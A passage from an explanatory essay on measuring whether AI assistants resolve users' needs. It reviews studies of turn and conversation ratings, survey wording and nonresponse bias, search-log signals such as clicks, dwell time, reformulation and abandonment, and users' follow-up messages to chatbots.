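| Average of highest and last turn | 5 | 3.5 | A |

The most common rule, taking the mean, gives B the higher score even though B failed, so a developer who chose assistants by average turn rating would choose B. The counting method that Smith and colleagues used also favours B, because B has the better rating in two of the three turns.

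When people combine impressions into an overall judgment, they may give more weight to early ones (a *primacy effect*) or to the latest (a *recency effect*). Smith and colleagues found signs of a recency effect when they used the marks for individual replies to predict the final rating out of 5. Later replies tended to count for more. *Investigating Cognitive Effects in Session-level Search User Satisfaction* (2019), a laboratory study of complex web searches, found that satisfaction with a whole session was most closely related to satisfaction with its last query.

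In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2022), five crowdworkers rated each of 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. The workers rated three selected replies first and then the whole conversation. Here too, the success of the final suggestion influenced the overall rating more than earlier turns did. One worker wrote approvingly that the system "finally recommends a good movie at the very end".

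These results may have different causes. Smith's workers stopped after a fixed number of messages and had nothing to resolve, so the extra weight on later turns could well be an effect of memory. In the film conversations, the last suggestion was often the one that met the need, so even someone with a perfect memory would give it more weight.

Chu and colleagues found, by contrast, that annotators' turn ratings predicted users' overall ratings best when the early turns had more weight. Their conversations were short, averaging about three replies, and perhaps the first reply often dealt with the main question while the last was a courtesy. If so, a rule that uses only the last turn would score the courtesy instead of the answer. It would also give the wrong score when the traveller learns that she can claim €20, then asks for somewhere to eat and gets a bad tip. Evaluators who want to use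 the last turn should at least use the last one that addresses the need in question.

There is little evidence on peaks. The *peak–end rule* holds that people remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. UX Tigers, a site about product design, applies the rule to customer support and sensibly advises companies to concentrate on the moment of resolution, but this is advice rather than a measurement. The 2019 search study is closer to one. It found that the average or highest usefulness of the pages a user clicked was a better indicator of satisfaction with a query than the relevance of the top results. The average worked as well as the peak, so this doesn't show that one excellent page made up for several poor ones.

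Huffman and Hochster of Google, in *How well does result relevance predict session satisfaction?* (2007), found a "surprisingly strong" relationship between the relevance of a few web search results and satisfaction with the whole session. The blog post *Predicting satisfaction with search* (2008) explains that they used only the first three results of the first query, and that the first result counted for much more if the user was looking for a particular website. Adding the number of pages viewed helped slightly. The blogger also noticed that they never tried the last query, so their success with the first one isn't evidence against a recency effect. The equivalent for an assistant would be to rate only its first reply. This might work where most needs take one turn, but it would have missed the traveller's problem, because the first reply looked fine.

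### What whole-conversation ratings add

We can also use the film study to compare ratings of single replies with ratings of whole conversations. Siro and colleagues asked whether each selected reply was relevant and interesting. For the whole conversation, they asked whether the system understood the user, completed the task by making a suggestion the user accepted, did so efficiently, and interested the user in something unfamiliar. They then measured how much of the variation in the overall rating each answer accounted for.

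Relevance accounted for 57 per cent and task completion for 69. The four whole-conversation questions combined accounted for 83 per cent, and adding both turn-level questions raised this to only 84, so turn ratings apparently add little to the prediction once an evaluator has asked about the whole conversation. The same people answered all the questions in one sitting, which probably strengthened the relationships between their answers. They were also outside readers rather than the people looking for films.

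Siro and colleagues found that 96 per cent of relevant replies came from conversations rated satisfactory, but so did 43 per cent of irrelevant replies. A conversation can recover from a bad turn. Raters were also satisfied with 64 per cent of the conversations that failed to produce a suitable film within three exchanges. Arousing interest predicted the overall rating as well as completing the task did, at 70 per cent. Asking for an overall impression is therefore a poor substitute for asking whether the user's need was resolved, at least where charm can make up for a missing answer.

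Chu and colleagues took a different route from turns to whole conversations. Their model assumes that a user carries on if she still has patience and isn't yet satisfied:

P(continue after turn t) = pₜ × (1 − sₜ)

Here pₜ is the probability that the user still has patience, and sₜ is the probability that the user already has enough information. The model estimates both from the satisfaction ratings, length and position of the turns so far. A turn's effect on satisfaction fades as the conversation goes on, but its effect on patience doesn't. Training fits the estimates to the points where real users stopped, and requires no ratings of whole conversations. The final score combines the remaining patience with the satisfaction estimates from every turn.

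Suppose the traveller has little patience left and little satisfaction, with p = 0.4 and s = 0.1. The chance that she continues is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Another user has plenty of patience and probably has her answer, with p = 0.9 and s = 0.6. Her chance of continuing is 0.9 × 0.4, also 0.36. In the model, both are equally likely to leave, so we can't tell them apart from the fact that they stopped. We have to use the ratings and lengths of the earlier turns.

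To test the model, Chu and colleagues took pairs of conversations by the same user, one that she had rated satisfactory and one that she hadn't, and predicted which was which. The median of the annotators' turn ratings was right 65 per cent of the time, and the model was right 70 per cent of the time. The annotators' ratings of whole conversations were right 65 per cent of the time before discussion and 69 per cent after. So a fairly simple model of stopping, with turn ratings as its input, was about as accurate as three annotators who had discussed their ratings.

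The median of the user's own turn ratings correctly predicted their rating of the whole conversation 86 per cent of the time, and the model barely improved on it. Users rated the whole conversation immediately after rating its turns, which probably made the two more consistent. Even allowing for that, who gives the turn ratings seems to matter more than how an evaluator combines them.

### Finding the turn that went wrong

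If the traveller answers "no" when asked whether she got what she needed, the developer knows that the conversation failed but not where. The fault was in the first reply, which should have asked who sold her the tickets. A low rating on that reply would show the developer where to look. This is the best argument for turn ratings, and Wang and colleagues make it for assistants generally. They argue that a few turns may decide how the user feels about the whole conversation, and a single score doesn't identify those turns. A developer can also act on a reason much more easily than on a low score, and their participants picked a main reason for each reply they rated 3 or below, such as too little detail, too little variety, a requirement not met or a plan that wouldn't work in practice.

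Participants in that study rated the replies after the conversation had ended, which let them take into account whether each reply had helped. The traveller might give the first reply a 4 when she reads it and a 2 once she knows that it didn't help her find an answer. Ratings collected during the conversation show what she thought of a reply at the time, and evaluators shouldn't mix them with ratings collected afterwards.

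Rating only a sample of turns is risky. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), participants chose between a human's reply and a model's at 23 points in a dialogue. Most preferred the human's reply at 20 of these points, but the share who chose the model's ranged from 5 per cent at turn 12 to 68 per cent at turn 19. An evaluator who looked only at turn 19 would have wrongly concluded that participants generally preferred the model's replies.

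Companies usually can't get ratings for every turn, because customers find constant questions annoying. In *Turn-Level User Satisfaction Estimation in E-commerce Customer Service*, Liang, Takanobu and colleagues (2021) inferred ratings for each turn from one label per conversation. They had 1,294 conversations from an online shop's support system, 840 labelled satisfied and 454 dissatisfied. Their model reads a conversation turn by turn, predicts how much each turn raises or lowers the customer's satisfaction, and adds up these changes to get the score so far.

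In each step of training, the model scores one conversation with a satisfied user and one with a dissatisfied user. Suppose it gives the first +0.3, +0.2 and −0.1, a total of 0.4, and the second +0.3, −0.4 and −0.6, a total of −0.7. The satisfied user's conversation has the higher total, so the model receives a reward of 1 for each conversation. In the wrong order, it would have received −1. Over many pairs, training makes the model more likely to give scores that put the conversations in the right order.

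On complete conversations, the finished model scored a satisfied customer's conversation higher than a dissatisfied customer's 86 per cent of the time. It also beat the alternatives at judging conversations several turns before they ended. The shop wanted these early predictions so that it could send its limited human staff to the unhappiest customers.

It is less clear whether the model identifies the turn at fault. Nobody had rated the individual turns, so Liang and colleagues could check only whether the totals were in the right order, and many different sets of turn scores would produce the same order. Accuracy fell to 78 per cent when they removed the information about what the customer wanted, but only to 83 per cent when they removed the text of the messages. Some of the score may therefore reflect the kinds of request that tend to go badly, such as refunds, rather than what the assistant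 wrote. A developer could use a sudden drop in the score to decide which turns to read first, but would still have to read them to find the fault.

*Offline and Online Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems* (Choi, Ahmadvand and Agichtein, 2019) also predicts satisfaction after each turn. The researchers used conversations that Amazon Alexa users had rated, and gave their model cues such as negative wording, repetition and changes of topic. According to Liang and colleagues, the turn labels came from detailed hand-written rules, which are hard to keep up to date as a service changes. Where real turn ratings are affordable, even a few hundred would help check predictions like these.

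### Wording the question and choosing the moment

The wording of a rating question determines which of satisfaction, success, correctness and effort people rate. In the study by Wang and colleagues, a 2 meant that the person was dissatisfied and did not have enough to make a decision, and a 4 meant that they were satisfied and had been helped, with room for improvement. Each rating combines a feeling with a judgement about usefulness. If the assistant correctly tells the traveller that nobody owes her anything, no point on the scale fits, because she is dissatisfied but has everything she needs to decide.

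Separate questions avoid this, and it may help to show them together. When Smith and colleagues asked about preference, humanness or interest in separate pairwise tests, the win rates hardly differed, as if people were giving a general verdict each time. When workers saw all three questions side by side for each reply, they marked 70 per cent of BlenderBot's replies as engaging and 70 per cent as human-like, but only 44 per cent as interesting. The layout may not be the whole explanation, but the result is a reason to put resolution next to satisfaction on the same screen. A short survey might read:

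1. Do you now have the information you needed? *Yes / Partly / No / I can't tell yet / I wasn't looking for anything in particular*
2. If yes or partly, did you get it from this conversation? *All of it / Some of it / No*
3. How satisfied are you with the conversation? *Satisfied / Neither / Dissatisfied*
4. What, if anything, is still missing?

The last option in the first question is for conversations without a definite need, like the ones Hicke and Tomlinson disagreed about. The second question stops the assistant from getting credit for what the railway told her on the phone. The scales are short because Chu and colleagues recommend two or three grades for outside annotators, as finer ones mostly add disagreement. They also found written reasons valuable when combining ratings. A reason such as "it never asked about my ticket" is useful to a developer even if only one person gives it.

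The order of the questions matters if the survey also asks about single turns. Chu and colleagues suspect that rating the turns first led their users to base the overall rating on them. Siro and colleagues put the turn questions and the overall questions on separate pages and didn't let workers go back to change their turn ratings, but the workers had still seen the turn questions first. It seems better to ask about resolution first, and then about the single replies.

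It is less clear when to ask. Asking after every reply interrupts the conversation, and early on the honest answer is usually "not yet". At the end of the conversation, the traveller remembers what happened but doesn't know whether the railway will pay. According to the psychological research that Smith and colleagues review, recency effects are also strongest when people give their judgement immediately, so a friendly last reply could make her answer more favourable. A week later, she knows more about the outcome but remembers less of the conversation. When the outcome is delayed, an evaluator can ask the first question at the end of the conversation, repeat it once the outcome should be known, and keep both answers.

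### The people who don't answer

Most surveys in a live product go unanswered, and the traveller had closed the window before anyone could ask her. Low response rates can bias the results as well as reduce the number of replies, because people who got what they needed may be more or less likely to respond than people who didn't.

Suppose an assistant resolves 600 of 1,000 needs, a true resolution rate of 60 per cent. If 6 per cent of the people it helped answer the survey and 3 per cent of the others do, the evaluator receives 36 yeses and 12 noes and reports a rate of 75 per cent. If the two response rates are reversed because unhappy users are keener to answer, the evaluator receives 18 yeses and 24 noes and reports 43 per cent. Surveying a million conversations would reduce the random error in these estimates but leave the bias unchanged.

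Weighting the answers corrects only for differences that the evaluator can observe. For example, an evaluator can weight phone users' answers to match their share of all users, but the result will still be biased if disappointed phone users leave without answering. Comparing two assistants with the same survey doesn't remove this bias, because the worse assistant may drive away more of the people who would have said no.

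Paying people helps researchers collect more ratings. Wang and colleagues paid participants about 8 to 10 yuan for each completed conversation and received ratings for nearly every turn. But their participants were given set tasks, and someone paid to plan a trip from a brief has less at stake than someone stranded at a station.

A cheaper approach is to follow up a random sample of the people who didn't respond. In the first example, 952 people didn't respond. The evaluator picks 100 of them at random, writes to them individually and offers a small payment. If all 100 answer and 59 say yes, the estimate for the whole group is 36 + 0.59 × 952, or about 598 resolved needs out of 1,000, which is very close to the true number. Some of the 100 will stay silent, and if 20 do, their missing answers could move the result by about 19 percentage points, compared with about 95 before the follow-up.

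## Inferring success from search logs

People who ignore a survey still leave a record of what they did, and search companies rely heavily on such records. Researchers call this *implicit feedback*, meaning evidence of satisfaction from what users do next rather than from a rating.

Suppose the traveller had typed "train delay missed connection refund" into a search engine instead of asking an assistant. The log would record her query, the results she saw, any result she opened, and the time and wording of her next query. The simplest approach counts any click as a success. Engineers later counted a click only if the user stayed on the page for a while, and then also checked whether the user searched again. Eventually they had to decide how to classify searches where the user neither clicked nor searched again.

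### Clicks and the 30-second rule

People click on what looks promising, and a result looks more promising at the top of the page. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, tracked students' eye movements while they answered ten questions using Google. The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. To find out whether this was because the first result was better, the researchers secretly swapped the top two for some students. Students who clicked only one of the two chose the more relevant result 15 times out of 16 when it was in first place, but only 7 times out of 17 when it was in second.

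The researchers also reversed the full list of results for another group, who clicked less relevant results on average. A click therefore depends on what else is on the page.

Clicks are more reliable for comparing results. If someone skips the second result and clicks the third, they probably read both descriptions and preferred the third. The preferences Joachims and colleagues inferred this way matched a human judge's 81 per cent of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 90 per cent of the time. Such preferences are accurate enough to improve a ranking but, like preference ratings of an assistant's replies, they don't show whether either result was adequate.

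Researchers have tried to measure success directly with *dwell time*, the time a user spends on a page after clicking. Fox, Karnawat and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search*, collected ratings through a browser add-on and found that clicks, dwell time and the way a session ended together predicted satisfaction well. Later researchers took from this work the rule that a click counts as a success if the user stays for at least 30 seconds.

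*Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (Kim, Hassan and colleagues, 2014) shows why one cut-off doesn't suit every page, using two visits that the rule misclassifies. One searcher spent 55 seconds on a page about abdominal aortic aneurysms, and assessors judged that it hadn't helped. Another spent 19 seconds finding out what to serve with chicken parmesan, and assessors judged that searcher satisfied.

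Their alternative sorts clicks into groups by topic, type of query and reading difficulty. For each group, it fits one curve to the dwell times of satisfied users and another to those of dissatisfied users, then checks which curve is higher at the observed dwell time. This takes a lot of data, so Kim and colleagues labelled 91,000 clicks automatically, counting a click as dissatisfied if the user then rephrased the query. The satisfied curve rose above the dissatisfied one at about 160 seconds for easy pages, 175 for moderate ones and more than 200 for difficult ones.

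These times are much longer than 30 seconds, partly because the researchers had chosen equal numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied clicks. The chance that a user who stayed for time t was satisfied is

P(satisfied | t) = s × f(t) / (s × f(t) + (1 − s) × g(t))

where s is the share of all clicks that satisfy, f(t) is the height of the satisfied curve and g(t) is the height of the dissatisfied one. Take a dwell time at which the dissatisfied curve is three times as high. With s at 0.5, the chance of satisfaction is 25 per cent. But when assessors judged a random sample of real searches, they rated 82.8 per cent of the clicks satisfactory, and with that value of s the chance rises to 62 per cent. The same stay on the same page would count as a failure in the balanced data and a success in live traffic, so a team can't safely copy a cut-off from a study with a different success rate.

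The researchers tested their method on 3,204 clicks that assessors had judged, half of them satisfactory. Dwell time alone gave the right label 57 per cent of the time, not much better than chance. Information about the query and the page, without dwell time, gave the right label 74 per cent of the time. Adding the fitted curves raised this to 81 per cent.

Users' own ratings also point to a longer cut-off than 30 seconds. In *Explicit In Situ User Feedback for Web Search Results*, Kim, Teevan and Craswell (2016) asked people for a thumbs up or down when they pressed the back button after visiting a result. The boundary between the two ratings was 87 seconds on the page. This figure covers only people who came back, because anyone who found the answer and closed the browser was never asked for a rating.

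Even the time a user spends on a page is difficult to measure. Kim, Awadallah and colleagues (2014) point out in *Comparing Client and Server Dwell Time Estimates for Click-Level Satisfaction Prediction* that estimates depend on what search data is available. A search engine's own log usually contains only the user's next click or query. If the traveller glances at a page for ten seconds, queues for coffee and searches again five minutes later, the log will show a five-minute visit.

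### What the next query adds

The next query can show that a long visit was a failure. *Beyond Clicks* gives the example of someone who searched for an accident in Greenfield, Minnesota, and spent 36 seconds on one of the results, so the 30-second rule would have counted the query as a success. The person then searched for a woman's death in a Greenfield accident. The page they had visited was about an accident in 2010, but they were probably looking for one that had happened the day before the search, in July 2012.

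A *reformulation* is a new query that restates the same need in the hope of a better result. A related query with a different purpose doesn't count. Hassan and colleagues examined pairs of consecutive queries by the same user in a week of search logs. When the second query came within five minutes and shared a word with the first, the first was 30 per cent less likely than average to have received a click of 30 seconds or more. When the queries shared a word but were more than five minutes apart, the first was 40 per cent more likely than average to have received such a click. Someone who looks up Christmas crafts for children, reads for a while and then looks up snowman crafts has probably found the first results useful.

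The researchers turned this into a rule. A second query is a reformulation if it comes no more than five minutes after the first and the number of words they share, allowing for small differences in spelling, is at least 35% of the number of words in the longer query.

Suppose the traveller searches for "train delay missed connection refund" and, two minutes later, "missed connection refund separate tickets". The queries share three of their five words, which gives 0.6, and the rule correctly classifies the second as a reformulation. But "missed connection refund claim form" would also score 0.6, even though she may have learned she is entitled to a refund and moved on to claiming it.

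The rule agreed with annotators 77 per cent of the time about whether a query was a reformulation. Its mistakes included pairs like "weather in new york city" and "hotels in new york city", which share four words out of five but are unrelated. Hassan and colleagues dealt with these by treating "new york city" as a single unit. They also added synonyms and the similarity of the two queries' search results, and trained a classifier that was right 87 per cent of the time.

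They then tried to predict satisfaction itself, using about 6,000 pairs of queries. At least three annotators examined each search session and judged whether the user was satisfied with the results of the first query. The figures below are percentages.

| Counted as a success | Correct overall | Satisfied queries identified | Dissatisfied queries identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any click | 38.9 | 64.2 | 21.5 |
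| A click of at least 30 seconds | 56.1 | 49.9 | 60.3 |
| A click of at least 50 seconds | 60.6 | 43.6 | 72.3 |
| No reformulation | 79.2 | 97.2 | 68.4 |
| Classifier using clicks and reformulation | 84.2 | 81.2 | 86.0 |

The "no reformulation" row uses the full set of features, so a team that applies only the simple rule shouldn't expect 79 per cent.

Clicks are a poor sign of satisfaction here. Judging by the figures, annotators rated about 60 per cent of the queries dissatisfied, so a program that always answered "dissatisfied" would have beaten the 30-second rule. Dissatisfied queries were also more likely than satisfied ones to have received a click (79 per cent against 64 per cent).

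The choice of data probably explains much of this. Every query in the test had another query after it in the same session, so the test left out people who clicked, found the answer and stopped searching. Those are the cases where a click is the best evidence of success. In the week of logs, a third of queries had no next query.

The labels are also a problem, because annotators saw the next query when they judged satisfaction with the first. Anyone who reads the two Greenfield queries together will conclude that the first one failed, which is the same inference the classifier makes. When the reformulation method predicted that a query had failed, the annotators had also judged it a failure 97.6 per cent of the time. Some of that agreement must be real, since people do rephrase searches that go badly, but some may come from the annotators and the program using the same clue. The annotators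 also saw the clicks, which could have influenced them too. The safest reading of the 79 per cent is that a program can reproduce what an outside reader would infer from the log, though that reader may not agree with the user, as Chu and colleagues found with conversations.

### Tasks that searchers rated themselves

*Beyond Clicks* also includes searchers' own ratings, collected in an earlier study. In that study, 218 people installed a browser add-on and rated 7,628 search tasks as they finished them. Almost all the tasks took five queries or fewer.

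| Queries in the task | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,581 | 521 | 89.8% |
| 2 | 1,163 | 275 | 80.9% |
| 3 | 421 | 129 | 76.5% |
| 4 | 172 | 61 | 73.8% |
| 5 | 97 | 39 | 71.3% |

The success rate falls with every extra query, but most longer tasks still succeed. Of the 2,357 tasks with two to five queries, 1,853 (79 per cent) ended with a satisfied user. Just over half of the failed tasks (521 of 1,025) ended after a single query.

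Counting every task with a second query as a failure would catch 504 of the 1,025 real failures, but it would also mislabel 1,853 successes as failures, nearly four for every real failure caught. This rule would classify about 68 per cent of tasks correctly. Calling every task a success would classify about 86 per cent correctly but find no failures.

A second query is weak evidence that a task has failed, and about half of failed tasks have no second query. The total number of queries is an even worse measure of quality, because people may search more when the results get worse, as they did when a bug damaged Bing's rankings.

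The content of later queries is more informative about success than their number. Consecutive queries were more alike in failed tasks than in successful ones, and the difference was clearest in the last pair. One successful searcher preparing for the GRE, a graduate school admissions test, used the word "powerprep" in the fourth query after finding it on a page reached through the third. Users who failed tended to keep rearranging the same words. They also waited less time between queries, an average of 73 seconds compared with 91 for users who succeeded.

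These averages don't show how accurately the classifier would identify failed tasks, because Hassan and colleagues didn't test it against the users' own ratings. No method based on the next query could have found the 521 failed tasks that ended after one query.

*Incorporating Query Reformulating Behavior into Web Search Evaluation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) also distinguishes kinds of reformulation, by comparing each query with the one before it. A user may narrow the search, broaden it, use a synonym, move to a parallel subject or start a new topic. People who had narrowed their search generally clicked further down the list, while people who had changed the subject might look only at the top two results. The researchers then adjusted standard measures of search quality according to whether the user had added, deleted, kept or changed words. The correlation between one common measure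 and users' satisfaction rose from about 0.44 to 0.47. The improvement was consistent across measures but small, and most of the variation in satisfaction remained unexplained.

### Leaving without a click

A search that ends after one query with no click, which search engineers call *abandonment*, could be one of the 521 failures or one of the 4,581 successes. If the traveller searches for the weather and the forecast appears above the results, she has no reason to click. Search engineers used to treat abandonment as a bad sign.

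In *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), who worked at Google, set out to measure how common good abandonment is, meaning that a user leaves without a click or another query because the results page has already met the need. They defined an abandoned query as one with no click and no further query for 24 hours. They randomly sampled queries from a week of logs in autumn 2008, taking 400 from phones and 400 from PCs in each of the United States and Japan, and 1,000 of each from China.

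They couldn't ask the users, so they judged the queries themselves. First, they looked at each query without its results and asked whether an ideal results page could have answered it. "Weather New York, NY" qualified. "Free ringtones" didn't, because that user wanted a download. "Baby come back" was a "maybe", since some people who type a song title only want the lyrics. Counting both "yes" and "maybe", these are the percentages of abandoned queries that could have been good abandonments:

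| | Phone | PC |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8 | 31.8 |
| China | 49.8 | 23.3 |
| Japan | 32.3 | 19.0 |

Li and colleagues intended these figures as an upper bound, and then checked the results pages that Google returned. On average across the three countries, the page clearly or possibly answered the query in 70 per cent of the potentially good abandonments on phones and 56 per cent of those on PCs.

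They thought phone users had simpler needs and more reason to avoid opening web pages, which were slow and awkward on phones then. In the American phone sample, 43 per cent of the potentially good abandonments were searches for a local address or phone number. Phones and results pages have changed a lot since 2008, so the percentages are out of date, but the method still shows how much the rate of good abandonment can depend on what users ask for. An assistant that handles mostly quick factual questions will have more satisfied users who leave without replying than one that handles refund disputes.

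The upper bound isn't strict either. One of the researchers was watching a basketball game and searched for "iupui", the initials of a university that was playing. Under the researchers' rules, this counted as a search for the university's website and couldn't be a good abandonment. But he only wanted to know what the letters stood for, and he put his phone away once he saw the full name in the results. Someone who sees only the query can misjudge the user's need in either direction.

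Some people abandon a search for reasons unrelated to the results. *Leaving So Soon?* (2012) surveyed searchers about past abandonments and asked others for their reasons at the moment they left. Satisfaction was a common reason, but one abandonment in five was unrelated to whether the user was satisfied. A traveller might have stopped because their train arrived, for example. *Why Searchers Switch* found that people change search engines mid-session because they are dissatisfied, want wider coverage or want to check what they have found, but the first engine's log shows only that they stopped.

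Phones provide some extra evidence, because their software can record what is on the screen and for how long. In *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2016), 60 people looked up facts such as a sports score or the colour of a celebrity's hair, and rated their satisfaction after each task. The researchers estimated how long people spent reading each part of the results page by multiplying the time it was visible by the fraction of the screen it filled. An answer box that fills half the screen for ten seconds and a quarter of it for another four gets 5 + 1 = 6 seconds.

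The total time people spent on the results page was unrelated to their satisfaction. People who spent longer on the answer boxes, relative to the size of the box, were more satisfied, and people who swiped more or saw more of the ordinary results were less satisfied, but these correlations were all weak. A classifier that combined these measures with information about the queries correctly classified 75 per cent of 461 abandoned queries. Always answering "dissatisfied" would have scored 68 per cent, and the touch and reading data added little, since the classifier scored 73 per cent without them. On a larger set of real queries, labelled by paid judges, the classifier scored 68 per cent, compared with 55 for always answering "dissatisfied".

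Users rated whole tasks, so Williams and colleagues had to work out a label for each query. If the user was satisfied, the researchers counted the last query as a success and the earlier ones as failures. Any query followed by another was therefore a failure by definition, so the labels have the familiar weakness of favouring methods that look at the next query. The paid judges saw the next query too.

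Williams and colleagues also tested an optimistic rule that counted an abandoned query as a success unless the user reformulated it. Only 45 per cent of the queries the rule counted as successes were labelled "satisfied" in the user study, and 49 per cent in the larger set. Intercom's assumed resolutions follow much the same logic. The percentages won't be the same in customer support, but they show how badly counting silent users as successes can overstate the success rate.

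Adding information about what the results page contained, such as whether it had a weather box, raised the accuracy in the user study to 78 per cent. The researchers left this information out of their main model because, if a weather box counts as evidence of satisfaction, engineers who tune the search engine to the measure will end up with more weather boxes, whether or not anyone wants them. *No Interaction as Indicator of Search Satisfaction* (Machmouchi, 2019) describes how Bing's engineers first treated certain page elements as a sign of success, then combined live data with offline judgements, and finally used the person's behaviour across the whole session. *Context-Aware Web Search Abandonment Prediction* (2014) likewise argues that a model should consider how an abandoned query relates to the user's earlier abandoned queries.

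### Assistants have few clicks to count

An assistant puts its answer in the reply, so nearly every conversation would count as abandoned by the standards of a search log. If the reply cites sources, a click on one is hard to interpret. The traveller might open the text of the regulation either because the assistant helped her find the right rule or because she didn't believe what it told her.

Reading time is no easier to use. A long reply takes longer to read than a short one, and a medical page takes longer than a recipe, so an evaluator would at least have to adjust for length and difficulty. Even then, the traveller could spend a minute reading a careful explanation of the conditions of carriage and still not know whether anyone owes her money. Measuring how long the relevant sentence was on her screen would help only if the reply included a sentence that answered her question.

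The weather-box problem also applies to assistants. A team might notice that satisfied users often receive replies with a specific amount or a list of steps, and start counting these as signs of resolution. An assistant tuned to that measure would give more amounts and steps, whether or not they resolved the user's question. The traveller, for example, received steps for claiming before anyone had established whether she had a claim.

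Reformulation looks like the most useful of the search measures, because people can still ask again when an answer doesn't help. But the word-matching rule suits chat badly, because people in a conversation can leave out important words that they would have to repeat in each search query. The traveller's "How do I claim?" shares almost no words with her opening message, although it serves the same need. In her next message, she says she still doesn't know whether anyone owes her anything. People rarely report failure this plainly in a search box, and a rule that only counts shared words would ignore it.

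The rule could also penalise the reply she most needed, a question about who sold her the tickets. If the assistant had asked, she might have answered within a minute that the same railway sold her both tickets, one for the delayed train and one for the missed connection. Because her message would come quickly and repeat several of her earlier words, the rule could count it as a reformulation and the assistant's question as a failure.

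## Reading users' follow-up messages to an assistant

Most follow-up messages are less plain than the traveller's complaint that she still didn't know whether anyone owed her anything. To use these messages, an evaluator has to sort them by type and then work out how often each type follows a good or a bad answer.

### Sorting the next message

Suppose the assistant has told the traveller that rail passengers can often claim refunds and compensation. She might do any of eight things next.

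| Next message | Example | What it suggests | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "My first train was late and I missed the second. Do I get a refund?" | The reply missed her need | She is now asking on behalf of a friend |
| Correction | "No, I mean the second ticket" | The assistant misunderstood her | She is the one who is mistaken |
| Complaint | "I still don't know if anyone owes me anything" | Her need is unmet | She is angry with the railway, not the reply |
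| Request for clarification | "What are conditions of carriage?" | The reply was unclear | The answer was right but used an unfamiliar term |
| Deeper question | "Does it matter that I used a booking site?" | She has learned enough to ask more | The reply should already have covered it |
| New topic | "Where can I eat near the station?" | She has finished with the first need | She has given up on it |
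| Thanks | "OK, thanks" | She has what she needed | She is being polite, or the answer is wrong |
| Nothing | (none) | Very little | The evaluator treats it as success or as failure |

A user's answer to the assistant's question fits none of these rows and should have its own label, so that nobody mistakes it for a rephrasing.

Researchers classify feedback differently. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, use five kinds: praise, rephrasing, pointing out a mistake, pointing out a mistake and saying how to fix it, and asking for something the reply left out. They count the last four as negative, so asking the assistant to label a plot's y-axis is negative feedback. Two of the researchers labelled about 54 of the same conversations to measure their agreement. Kappa was 0.74 when they only had to separate praise, negative feedback and no feedback, and 0.60 with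 the full list.

Under a definition this broad, most follow-up messages contain feedback. In 34 randomly sampled WildChat conversations, 30 of the users' second messages did. In their work on WILDREWARD, however, Peng and colleagues found that about 82 per cent of follow-ups carry no explicit feedback. The samples differ, but much of the gap probably comes from whether a request for a missing detail counts as feedback.

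*Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of risk warnings for chatbot users, uses a stricter rule. Its language-model judge may assign a specific label only if the wording of the user's next message supports it. The judge labels any other message on the same topic "continues without observable change". This seems the better default for measuring resolution, although it leaves many conversations in the unknown group.

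### When people repeat or correct themselves

A correction is especially useful to a developer because it often contains part of the right answer. *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes how Amazon used this to improve its voice assistant, Alexa. The paper lists signs that a user is dissatisfied, such as interrupting or cancelling a response, leaving before the task is complete, starting the next request with "no" or "I said", sounding frustrated, and rephrasing. Other signs come from Alexa itself, such as error messages and long delays.

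Suppose a user asks for a song, and Alexa treats the request as a general-knowledge question. The user interrupts and asks again in simpler words, and this time the song plays to the end. The method assumes that the interpretation that worked the second time was also right for the first request. Pairs like this train a model to choose a better interpretation of failed requests from Alexa's highest-ranked options. A separate model first picks out the failures it can predict from the request and its context. These are likely to be systematic faults, so one impatient user has little effect.

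Park and colleagues then compared the old and new interpretations of 2,000 requests, 200 from each of ten areas. The new interpretation was better in 367 cases and worse in 196, and nearly all the rest were ties. In the Knowledge area it was better in 77 cases and worse in 25, but in shopping the counts were only 9 and 7. The difference was statistically significant in five of the ten areas. Rephrasings are therefore informative enough to improve a product on average, though about one interpretation got worse for every two that got better.

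The method's assumption is safest when both requests call for the same action, such as playing a particular song. If the traveller asks again and adds that she bought the tickets from a booking site, she might get an excellent answer, but it would be wrong for someone who asked her original question after buying from a railway. The developer should learn from this pair that the assistant needed to ask who sold the tickets.

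### Errors that draw no complaint

Users often tolerate poor replies before they complain. In *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot*, See and Manning (2021) studied Chirpy Cardinal, a chatbot that Alexa customers in the United States could talk to for as long as they liked. They looked for eight kinds of dissatisfied reply, including asking what the bot meant, saying it had misheard, criticising it, objecting to a personal question and asking to stop. About 11.6 per cent of users' replies to the bot's generated messages contained at least one.

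To compare these replies with actual errors, an annotator read 100 randomly chosen exchanges without seeing the user's reply. The annotator marked whether the bot had repeated itself, ignored the user, invented something or made some other error, and found an error in 53 of its messages. Only 8 of those 53 users (15 per cent) expressed dissatisfaction in their next message. Some users instead taught the bot, for example by explaining what cleaning a room involves. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 8 to 27 per cent, but even at 27 per cent, complaints would miss nearly three-quarters of errors.

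People with a practical problem may complain more readily than people chatting to a small model that often gives confused replies. But the traveller also let the first reply pass and complained only after the second. A developer who blamed the reply just before the complaint would blame the second reply, which listed the steps for claiming, rather than the first. See and Manning found that frustration builds up in this way. Users who were already dissatisfied were more likely to criticise the bot or quit after another error, and more likely to be offensive even after a good reply.

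Some complaints have little to do with the last reply. Objections to personal questions had the weakest relationship with errors, since people differ in what they will tell a chatbot. In 28 per cent of complaints about repetition, the annotator had found no error, perhaps because the bot was repeating something from earlier in the conversation. The most common sign of dissatisfaction was a request to stop, but every user has to ask to stop eventually.

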